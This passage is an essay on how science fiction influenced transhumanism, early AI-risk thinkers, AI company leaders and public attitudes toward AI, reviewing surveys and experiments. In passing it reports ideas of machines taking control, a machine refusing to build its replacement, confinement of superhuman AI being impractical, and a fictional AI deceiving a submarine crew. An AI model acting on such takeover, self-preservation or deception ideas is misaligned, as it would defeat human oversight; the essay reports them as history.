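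Olaf Stapledon brought this material into the novel. The University of Liverpool, whose archive holds his timelines for *Last and First Men* (1930), says Haldane and H. G. Wells strongly influenced the book. The plots support this, since in both Haldane's essay and Stapledon's novel people move to Venus because the Moon is going to wreck the Earth. Haldane's sister, the novelist Naomi Mitchison, was Stapledon's friend and later helped shape his *Star Maker* (1937). The Great Brains in *Last and First Men* also resemble Bernal's disembodied thinkers, but Bernal's book had come out only a year before the novel, and the likeness alone doesn't show that Stapledon had used it.

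Other novelists answered Haldane with alarm. Aldous Huxley, who knew the Haldane family well, turned artificial wombs into the baby factories of *Brave New World*. C. S. Lewis had made clear that he modelled Weston, the villainous scientist in *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), on Haldane's writing, but the novelist and critic Brian Aldiss mistook the character for an attack on Stapledon.

In Times Higher Education's *Last and first man of vision*, Arthur C. Clarke recalled finding *Last and First Men* in Minehead public library in 1931 and said no other book had influenced his life more. He also called Bernal's book the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made.

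The word "transhumanism" came from the same circle. Aldous's brother Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first head of UNESCO, proposed it in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957) as a name for the belief that humanity as a whole can transcend itself. He had already used the word in a 1951 lecture, although Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, described the 1957 use as probably the first. Huxley meant something milder than later transhumanists do. He wrote of "man remaining man", doubted that people would leave the Earth in the near future and thought there were firm limits to what human biology could achieve.

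Haldane, Bernal and Julian Huxley all supported some form of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, though Haldane and Huxley attacked Nazi race science. American states forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and the Nazis murdered millions they called inferior. After the war, few people wanted to hear about planned improvements to the species. According to Bostrom, science-fiction writers such as Clarke, Asimov and Lem then became the main people discussing transhumanist themes.

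At least one movement, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), came directly out of those magazines. Robert Ettinger, whose *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962) launched the movement, credited a story he had read as a boy, Neil R. Jones's "The Jameson Satellite" (1931). In the story, machine-bodied aliens find a professor's frozen corpse in orbit and revive his brain.

### What Turing and Good took from fiction

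The mathematician Alan Turing drew on Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a radio talk about what would follow if people could build thinking machines. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, written for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) expected intellectuals to object for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they would be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. Machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", he argued, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should at some stage expect machines to "take control", and referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for how it might happen.

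Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think lists the three chapters of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* about machines among its references, although it dates the novel seven years too early. Turing borrowed Butler's idea that machines would take control, but his reason was that they would think better than people. Butler's machines win because people come to depend on them, which could happen even if the machines were stupid.

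In another talk that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing made the point without mentioning a novel. He said that even if people kept control of the machines, perhaps by cutting off the electricity at critical moments, they would still "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

I. J. Good had worked with Turing during and after the war. His 1965 paper introduced the ultraintelligent machine. In a much less well-known passage just after his remark about the last invention, Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point "outside of science fiction", and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

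That shows Good knew stories containing the idea, but not that he got it from them. His references suggest that the idea went back further in his own work. For the intelligence explosion he cited three of his own works, a 1951 book review, a 1959 IBM research report and a 1962 essay. Muehlhauser (2012) quoted the 1959 report, in which Good had already written that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a good enough machine began designing better ones. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" had described much the same process in 1932, but Good named no story, and he may have worked the idea out for himself before noticing it in fiction.

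One objection that Good considered may have come from fiction. In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he allowed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but he gave no source for the idea. Three years later he attributed the refusal to "one science fiction story", in which the machine did not wish to lose its job. Both times he answered that the machine could improve itself instead.

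In the 1962 essay, Good also supposed that America and Russia might build the first two such machines, which would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government. Four years later, D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, in which an American and a Soviet computer join together in the same way. Jones could have read Good, but there is no evidence that he did, and rival supercomputers were an obvious thing to imagine during the Cold War.

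Later writers on AI tended to leave out the references to fiction when they quoted these passages by Turing and Good. Muehlhauser ended Turing's sentence at "take control", just before the reference to *Erewhon*. Bostrom ended his quotation from Good before the remark about science fiction, and even Vinge, a novelist, replaced the remark with an ellipsis. Vinge and Bostrom both discussed science fiction elsewhere in the same essays, so they weren't avoiding the subject. But a reader who knows Turing and Good only from these quotations won't learn that either man mentioned fiction.

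Good's ideas also passed back into fiction. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Stanley Kubrick consulted him about computers for *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Clarke's novel names Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as the researchers whose work on neural networks made HAL possible. Half a century later, Stephen Wolfram (2018) wrote in *Learning about the Future from 2001* that people the film had influenced to some degree, himself included, had built some of the technology that followed. When his company launched the question-answering system Wolfram|Alpha in 2009, the system's error message paid homage to the film.

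### Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who was also a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University, wrote about the "singularity" in both fiction and nonfiction. He raised the idea at an AI conference in 1982, named it in a 1983 opinion article, and built his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* around it. In March 1993 he presented a paper on it to engineers at the VISION-21 Symposium, held by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine with roots in the Californian counterculture, printed a slightly different version of the paper that winter.

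The fuller text, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, has numbered references like a scientific paper, and they include Stapledon's *Star Maker*, Asimov's "Runaround" and Bear's "Blood Music" alongside nonfiction by Good and Moravec. Vinge also treated the trouble writers were having imagining the near future as an early symptom of the Singularity, and he expected people in other creative fields to notice it next.

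Vinge thought that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 and that nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country which forbids one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules like those Asimov made famous. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the dangerous models. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and still safely use what they produced, but Vinge thought confinement impractical.

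Vernor Vinge wrote that, for all his technological optimism, he would be more comfortable viewing the singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty. That unease faded as the idea spread. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted a date of 2045 and treated the event largely as a triumph. Fiction had influenced Kurzweil too. In the book's opening pages he recalled the Tom Swift Jr. adventures of his childhood, in which a young inventor always finds the idea that saves the day. Transhumanists never agreed about the singularity. Nick Bostrom recorded that some thought it likely, while others expected no sudden change.

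### From a mailing list to AI safety

By then transhumanism had moved a long way from Haldane and Bernal, socialists who hoped science would help bring down capitalism. According to Bell and Taillandier, the movement's politics shifted over the century from socialism to liberalism, its centre moved from Britain to the United States, and computing and AI joined biology as the technologies that mattered most.

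FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, was a former diplomat who published novels before he became a futurist. In 1970 he counted science-fiction writers among the "new revolutionaries", along with geneticists and cosmonauts. He wanted computer networks to replace governments.

In 1988 Max More and Tom W. Bell, two students in California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. Its readers, the extropians, combined transhumanism with a libertarian faith in free markets, and some hoped to found new societies at sea or in space. More named FM-2030 and the science-fiction writer Robert Anton Wilson as predecessors. He also drew on Friedrich Nietzsche and openly urged his readers to realise Nietzsche's vision. Bostrom, however, called the resemblance between transhumanism and Nietzsche's overman superficial and thought John Stuart Mill at least as close a relative. That may be true of the ideas Bostrom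 wanted to defend, but More's use of Nietzsche complicates the movement's account of its own origins.

The extropians' email list was probably more influential than their magazine. Its regulars in the mid-1990s included the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager, having come across Vinge's idea in a collection of Vinge's stories. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which took its name from Vinge's word. At first he wanted to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible, but within a few years he had concluded that one would probably be disastrous unless its designers first solved alignment. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became one of the first organisations to work on alignment.

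Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to make transhumanism academically respectable and to welcome people who weren't libertarians. It had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005. That year Bostrom became director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg also worked. The institute studied both human enhancement and existential risk until it closed in 2024. Bostrom's arguments persuaded philanthropists as well as philosophers, and Bell and Taillandier link those arguments to more than $300 million of spending on AI safety since 2015.

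The same network helped start AI companies. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has said that a book by Kurzweil convinced him to take human-level AI seriously. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became an early backer. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about the dangers of general AI. In 2023, however, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building it and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

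### What AI executives say they owe to fiction

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, has borrowed openly from science fiction. SpaceX, his rocket company, lands boosters on ships called *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after starships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Musk also used Banks's term "neural lace" for the kind of brain implant his company Neuralink develops. xAI's chatbot, Grok, is named after a Martian verb in Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*, and the company said it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In 2018 Musk described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks".

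Iain M. Banks would probably have been surprised that Elon Musk took the ships, the implants and the easy-going freedom from the Culture novels but left out the economics on which Banks thought the freedom depended. The Culture has no money and no owners, and in his notes on it Banks wrote that a planned economy could be more productive, and morally better, than one left to the market.

Altman made his best-known reference to science fiction on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. He posted the word "her", the title of Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his operating system. The year before, he had called the film's depiction of how people would talk to an AI prophetic and said it had more than a little inspired his company. After the demonstration, Scarlett Johansson, who voiced the system in the film,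 disclosed that she had turned down Altman's request to voice ChatGPT, and objected that one of its voices sounded very much like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice, but said it had hired a different actress before approaching Johansson and had not meant to imitate her.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, drew on Banks's novel *The Player of Games* in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay, named after a poem by Richard Brautigan, describes how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. In the novel, a man from the Culture visits a brutal empire that chooses its ruler through an elaborate game, and he beats the emperor by playing according to the Culture's values. Amodei used the story to illustrate his hope that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the long run. Because Banks invented the game, its outcome isn't evidence for that hope, but Amodei had already argued for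 it on other grounds. He also complained that people who discuss radical AI futures often adopt a "sci-fi" tone, which makes others take them less seriously.

### The novelists' complaints

Some writers whose ideas have spread this way dislike the result. Charles Stross followed the extropians' discussions in the 1990s and used them in *Accelerando*. By 2011 he was complaining on his blog that readers of the novel took him for a zealot who believed in the imminent singularity and "the uploading of the libertarians". Many transhumanists admire Greg Egan's fiction about people who exist as software, but he mocked transhumanists in *Zendegi* (2010), where a group called the Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project courts a rich donor.

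Stross made his fullest complaint in a 2023 talk, "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from an internet joke about a technology company that proudly builds the horror described in a classic novel called *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. He said that science-fiction writers are entertainers who need to sell books, so they choose futures for their drama. He added that billionaires who read those books as teenagers now have the money to build the futures they remember, which often carry the prejudices of mid-century American editors such as Campbell.

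Ted Chiang thought technology executives who imagined superintelligence were describing themselves, not copying novels as Stross believed. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends civilisation in order to grow more of them. Chiang observed that a machine that pursues growth without regard for the people it harms behaves like a badly regulated company. When Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, he wrote, "what it comes up with is no-holds-barred capitalism".

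The business habits Chiang describes may help to explain why the fear of superhuman machines caught on among executives in California, but they can't explain where it came from. Sixty years earlier, in 1951, Turing and Good already expected machines to surpass people. Turing worked at a British university and Good for British intelligence, and neither had a start-up.

### What the borrowing explains about company decisions

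Fiction fully explains some small decisions, such as naming a landing platform *Of Course I Still Love You*, which comes from Banks. *Her* may partly explain the design of ChatGPT's voice, since Altman said so, but Apple had released a talking assistant two years before the film reached cinemas, and other companies were also developing conversational voices.

Science fiction probably influenced who entered the field of AI. Around 2010 few investors wanted to fund general AI and many researchers thought it faintly disreputable, so the people who chose it anyway needed some other reason to think it possible and important. Novels gave some of them that reason. But Legg credited Kurzweil's forecasts, Altman credited Yudkowsky's arguments, and Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, so there is at least as much evidence for the influence of futurist non-fiction. It is also hard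 to infer the influence of science fiction from what AI executives read, because millions of people read it and never start an AI company, and children who already love computers are more likely to pick it up.

Documents about the largest decisions suggest influences other than fiction. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed an email that Altman sent him in May 2015, while they were discussing the project that became the company. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Vinge had made the same argument about competition. Altman may or may not have got it from him, but it would have been just as persuasive to someone who had never read a novel.

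Reading the same fiction hasn't led people to agree on policy either. Musk and Amodei both admire Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, yet they disagree publicly about how to regulate and train AI. Companies whose leaders cite different books, or none, buy the same chips and sell much the same products. Admirers also don't follow the plots very closely. *Her*, for example, ends with the operating systems outgrowing the people who love them and leaving.

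## Does science fiction change what people expect of AI?

Science fiction supplies many of the images people use when they talk about AI, but there is little evidence that watching it turns the public as a whole against the technology. In March 2020, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the *Terminator* films. Those people supported AI about as much as others of similar background did.

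### How a story might change a belief

Researchers usually propose one of two mechanisms. The first is cultivation, which the communication scholar George Gerbner and his colleagues described in the 1970s. People who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe that the real world resembles the one on the screen. For example, heavy viewers see far more crime on television than in life and tend to overestimate their own danger. The effect comes from repetition, so no single programme matters much. Later researchers applied the idea to separate genres, since hospital dramas show a different world from space adventures.

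If cultivation theory applies to AI, people who watch hostile machines for years should come to expect AI to be hostile. But this prediction depends on what viewers see, and researchers who coded samples of fictional AIs found many more helpers and companions than the genre's reputation suggests.

The second mechanism is narrative transportation, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock's term for becoming absorbed in a story. An absorbed person attends to the characters and to what will happen next, and has less attention left for arguing with the premises. A viewer hoping that Sarah Connor will escape the Terminator is unlikely to ask why a defence computer would want to survive. Unlike cultivation, transportation could change a belief after one film.

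Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, describe a possible cycle in which engrossing stories shift viewers' beliefs a little and also make them want more stories of the same kind. Science fiction may have a weaker effect than realistic drama, however. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, cite experiments in which readers used information from a story to answer questions about the real world. They did so less when the story had a fantastic setting, perhaps because they regarded the information as made up.

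### What happens when researchers choose the film

Randomly assigning people to watch different films can separate a film's effect from the tastes of people who like that sort of film. Appel's team did this with 56 students. Twenty-nine watched *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), which has no robots and is about a man who says he is building a time machine.

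The students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do. They scored a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not noticeably more willing to use such a robot, and the gap of 0.16 points could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect path. The film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their principles better, and students who felt that way were more willing to use one. Only the first step is experimental, because the study randomly assigned students to see the film but could not assign them to feel that robots suited them. The sample was also too small to rule out a half-point gain in willingness.

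The students found the two films equally absorbing, and the most absorbed students did not respond differently from the rest. The researchers warned that a story about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect than *Robot & Frank*, which is an affectionate film.

Two of the same researchers, Martina Mara and Markus Appel, had earlier compared a short story about a robot with a leaflet about the same robot. People who read the story found the robot less eerie. In the two experiments that tested complete stories about robots, fiction made the machines easier to understand or less unsettling, though neither story was dark.

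Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction affects the political argument over autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a treaty against the weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, the researchers varied whether the questions used the term "killer robots". They also asked which science-fiction films and series people had seen. Half the sample got this question before the ones about the weapons and half got it afterwards, to test whether a reminder of the films would change people's answers.

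Young and Carpenter explained on the political-science site Good Authority that neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect overall. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but this is a correlation, because the two had randomised the wording and order of the questions but not the viewing. In the experiment, asking about the films first made the most devoted viewers more opposed and left everyone else's views unchanged.

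Several members of Brewer's team also ran an experiment, published in 2021, that paired short texts about AI with pictures. Support for AI was highest among people who read about social progress beside pictures of friendly robots. It was lowest among those who read about AI as a Pandora's box beside pictures of menacing machines such as Skynet. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the field, Pintér (2026) takes this to mean that science-fiction films may fundamentally affect whether the public accepts AI. An experiment with still pictures and short texts is weak evidence for such a broad claim about films. The result applies more directly to how newspaper editors illustrate stories about AI, for example with a photograph of the Terminator.

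In another study that Pintér describes, 128 engineering students watched films, read an article about people and robots, and then answered questions. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic, but Pintér points out that we don't know what they thought before the films. Pintér reviewed English-language research published up to 2025 and found few experiments that directly measure the effect of science fiction, and no studies that follow its long-term effects, which are needed to test cultivation.

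### Surveys of people who already watch it

Surveys have reached thousands of people, but their results conflict. In 2015 Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed 1,541 American adults and found that those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI, even after allowing for differences such as age and education.

Brewer's team interviewed 1,205 of their 1,936 respondents again about six months later, in the autumn of 2020, to see whose support for AI had changed. Watching science fiction did not predict any change, but following technology news predicted a small rise. On a five-point scale, support rose about a third of a point more among people who followed such news almost daily than among those who rarely did.

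Science fiction did matter slightly in combination with other habits. The link between watching science fiction and support for AI was more positive among people who followed technology news more, and more negative among those who talked about technology more with friends, family or colleagues. Brewer and colleagues suggested that the news, which mostly presented AI as progress, encouraged viewers to think of the friendlier machines, while conversations may have focused on the frightening ones. They did not record any conversations, so this remains a guess. Adding all the combinations to the statistical model raised the share of variation in attitudes that it explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%.

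Six months is also a short time to detect cultivation. A 50-year-old who has watched science fiction since childhood may have absorbed its influence long before the first interview, and a study of later changes would miss that.

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 people in the United States where they got their information about AI. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think that AI could replace human jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news.

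Whether people found AI on screen realistic made more difference. Among people with a clear view of the future of AI, 83% of those who found it realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. People who found it realistic were also much more likely to say they could feel affection for an AI, and less likely to mention lost jobs or surveillance.

Nader and colleagues also reported that people who found AI on screen realistic were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a possible takeover (108 of 455 people, or 24%, against 33 of 175, or 19%). They describe the difference as statistically significant, but on those counts alone it could easily be chance. The link with optimism is much stronger. The two beliefs are compatible, since someone can think that AI will probably turn out well and still think that it could take over.

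### Why people who watch dark films may like the technology

Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 about mind uploading and terraforming (making another planet habitable for people). People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing both. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with about 0.3 points more support for uploading, measured from 0 to 4. Uploading was not popular overall, averaging 1.7.

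Transportation, or immersion in a story, was less consistently linked to people's views. People who said they became immersed in science fiction were more likely to think that both technologies would arrive, but immersion did not explain the support for uploading. The measure was rough because Brewer and Cuddy asked only regular viewers how immersed they felt and gave everyone else a zero. A high score therefore partly reflects how often someone watches.

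The link between viewing and support is surprising because so many of these stories are grim. Researchers have found similar links for therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. Brewer and Cuddy include AI in this list, but AI fits less well. In Brewer's own panel, support was higher only among viewers who also followed technology news. Liang and Lee found more fear, and Young and Carpenter found more opposition to weapons.

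The film scholar David Kirby has offered one explanation, arguing that films present *prototypes*, technologies that work and that people in the story have a reason to want. Viewers may remember the technology more fondly than the story's warning about it. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) is a horror story about virtual reality, yet it created enthusiasm for developing the technology. The *Jurassic World* films may likewise have raised support for bringing back the mammoth, because audiences go to see the dinosaurs, even though the characters who revive extinct animals come to harm.

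Another explanation is that "science fiction" covers stories with opposite messages. In the *Black Mirror* episode "San Junipero", uploading reunites two dead lovers in a pleasant seaside town, while in "White Christmas" a man keeps copies of people's minds as prisoners and servants. People who had watched only one of these episodes would give the same answer when asked how often they watch science fiction, whichever one it was. Young and Carpenter did ask about particular titles, and according to Pintér, people who had watched frightening series such as *Terminator* were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons than people who had watched *Star Trek*.

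Science fiction may also have no effect at all, and people who like technology may choose to watch it. Brewer and Cuddy acknowledged that their survey cannot show which came first, but thought it might seem implausible that many people hold views on mind uploading strong enough to shape what they watch. Even without such views, a general enthusiasm for gadgets and space could lead someone both to watch *Star Trek* and to approve of uploading the first time a pollster mentions it. Brewer and Cuddy controlled for age, income, religion and several other differences, and for interest in science news, which probably captures part of that enthusiasm but not all of it. The surveys that found more fear have the same problem, because an anxious person may be drawn to stories about disaster.

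Comparing viewers with non-viewers could also hide a real effect, because people learn the plots without seeing the films. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) quotes a Hungarian student who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If everyone picks up the idea of a robot uprising from jokes, headlines and stock photographs, people who never watch science fiction can't serve as a control group.

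Reviewers have drawn different conclusions from this literature. Duan, Ma’rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI. But they reviewed only nine studies, and they searched for work on the "impact of negative stereotypes" and the "implications of harmful stereotypes". Such a search is unlikely to find studies in which fiction had no effect or made people keener on AI.

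Pintér's review is broader and its conclusion more cautious. Pintér concludes that the effect of science fiction depends heavily on context and is not linear, so more viewing does not simply produce more fear. News, conversation, generation, national culture and contact with real machines all seem to matter. When people in one study met an actual robot, their expectations and fears moved towards what they saw. Pintér's conclusion fits the surveys better than Duan's does, though "context" can be used to explain any result. Without more experiments, it is hard to say which contexts matter and by how much.

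### Imagining a future and expecting it

People can know a story well without believing it. For the 2019 study *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented 1,078 people in the United Kingdom with the four hopes and four fears from *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They asked participants which they had heard before and how each made them feel, on a scale from very concerned to very excited.

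| Idea | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% |
| AI medicine lets people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% |
| AI strengthens the military | 30% | 17% | 34% |
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 8% | 51% |
| People prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 8% | 51% |
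| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% |

Only two of the eight ideas excited more people than they worried, and two of the supposed hopes, the perfect friend and the stronger army, mostly worried people. Cave and colleagues did not ask what people watched, so their results do not show that fiction caused the worry. They did ask respondents to describe AI to a friend, and only 14 of the 622 who did so mentioned a film, series or other fiction. Another 156 mentioned robots, which could reflect the influence of films, but robots also appear in factories and on the news.

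Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter, who also wrote the 2026 review, studied a subtler effect by interviewing 60 university students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

Students easily came up with bad futures, describing wars against robots or simply saying "Like the Matrix!" and assuming the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, and many barely differed from the present. One student imagined a house full of devices that work like robot vacuum cleaners, and another hoped that robots would do the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They argue that it matters politically because people who can't picture a good outcome in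 any detail will find it hard to demand one.

Few of the students believed the films. Most thought that the films exaggerated some truth, and that anything like their plots was 100 to 200 years away. A few had come to like AI more because they found the films unfairly negative. Yet 50 of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them.

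The interviews are good evidence that students describe bad futures in the language of films, but weaker evidence that films caused the gap. Stories of creations that turn on their makers are much older than cinema, and a disaster may be easier to describe than a society that is doing well. Asking students for a *very* negative future also encourages spectacular answers.

The later group of students relied less on films. ChatGPT had appeared between the two rounds, and they talked more about tools they had used and about misinformation and jobs. This also matters for older research, because Young and Carpenter, Liang and Lee, Cave's team, Nader's team and Brewer's panel all collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when many people knew AI mainly from film, television and voice assistants. Fiction may have less influence on people who use AI every day, though a few of the later students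 thought ChatGPT made the old films seem more plausible.

### The "sci-fi alibi"

Jenny Kitzinger, a British media researcher, questioned why experts are so ready to blame science fiction. She interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied documents and media coverage, mainly about biotechnology. In a 2010 article, she argued that science fiction serves as an alibi for supporters of a new technology, who can avoid answering the public's worries by saying that people have watched too many films.

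Kitzinger also pointed to a double standard. Experts readily say that science fiction inspired their own careers and regard that influence as healthy, but they treat its influence on everyone else as contamination. This implies that only scientists have a factual view of the future, even though their hopes for a technology are also guesses.

Her earlier research with Emma Hughes supports her view. They ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews in Britain about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but many did so as a joke or as shorthand for a concern they already had. Someone who says "Frankenstein" may mean that companies release products before anyone understands them, a reasonable worry that doesn't depend on the novel. Similarly, when Young and Carpenter asked Americans why they opposed autonomous weapons, only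 a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or military reasons.

People are not always aware of what has influenced them, as the Budapest students showed, so their stated reasons don't prove that films had no effect. But Kitzinger's argument doesn't depend on films having no influence, because a worry that starts with a film can still be justified. The way to find out is to examine the worry itself. Vicsek and Pinter add that a real danger may be easier to dismiss when it resembles a film plot.

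### Films that reached a president

A film can matter without changing average opinion if someone powerful sees it. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983, soon after it opened. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot to officials and members of Congress at a meeting a few days later, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

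Congress also noticed the film. In a 1984 report on a bill against computer crime, a House committee described the film's portrayal of a home computer dialling into other machines as realistic.

The writers of *WarGames* had consulted Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about insecure military computers since 1967. Through the film, the president received an expert's warning that had not reached him by ordinary routes. Reagan's directive did not address the film's second danger, a computer that controls the missiles and can't tell a game from a war.

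The second case is more recent and less clear. In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. On 30 October that year Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

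But Biden was already concerned about AI. His administration had published principles for AI in 2022 and had been negotiating safety commitments with AI companies before the film opened. Reed's remark suggests that the film made an existing worry more vivid, but it is hard to find anything in the order that the film changed. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Commissioning more hopeful stories

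Some organisations have concluded that the public needs different fiction about AI. The best known is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Emilia Javorsky, who directed the institute's futures programme, recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

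The institute has run a Worldbuilding Competition in which teams describe a plausible and attractive world with advanced AI in 2045. In one entry a central AI distributes goods fairly, and in another people belong to digital nations without territory. The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest with Hollywood, Health & Society, an organisation that works with television writers. The winning script of the first contest, in 2022, is a murder mystery set in a town where AI serves everyone equally well.

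The institute has also used frightening fiction. To support a ban on autonomous weapons, it released *Slaughterbots* in 2017, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones assassinate students and politicians. Google, which has a commercial interest in how AI is portrayed, began funding short films about people and AI in 2025.

People who want better stories about AI disagree about what those stories need. Jennifer Chubb and her colleagues, who interviewed experts about an "AI story crisis", wanted more realistic stories about existing systems. Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious ones, detailed enough to argue about, that show how a society might be better organised and not only more convenient. They recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Nader's team doubted that realism is the right thing to ask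 for. Audiences expect science fiction to depart from reality, whereas an inaccurate television storyline about HIV can mislead people about a disease they might catch.

There is not yet good evidence that any of this changes the public's expectations. Scientific American reported that entertainment strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI, but cited the survey by Nader's team, which could not show cause and effect. The article also mentioned research at the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative had more hostile conversations with it. That is evidence that expectations affect how people use AI, but it does not show that a new film would change those expectations. (Whether stories also affect the AI models that train on them is a separate question.)

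The closest test of a hopeful story is still the study that used *Robot & Frank*. The film gave viewers a clear picture of a helpful machine, which is roughly what the Budapest students lacked, but no measurable wish to use one. A scriptwriting contest faces a further obstacle, because a script can't affect the public until someone films it and people choose to watch. Organisers could test the rest of the idea quite cheaply by showing finished films to randomly chosen viewers and asking them some months later to describe a future they would like.

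## How reliable are stories and futurist forecasts as guides to the future?

Stories are poor evidence of how likely a future is, though they can show that it is possible. Forecasts that give dates are easier to check. Several early ones put the date when machines would match people decades too soon, and some recent ones have been too cautious.

### Why a story is weak evidence

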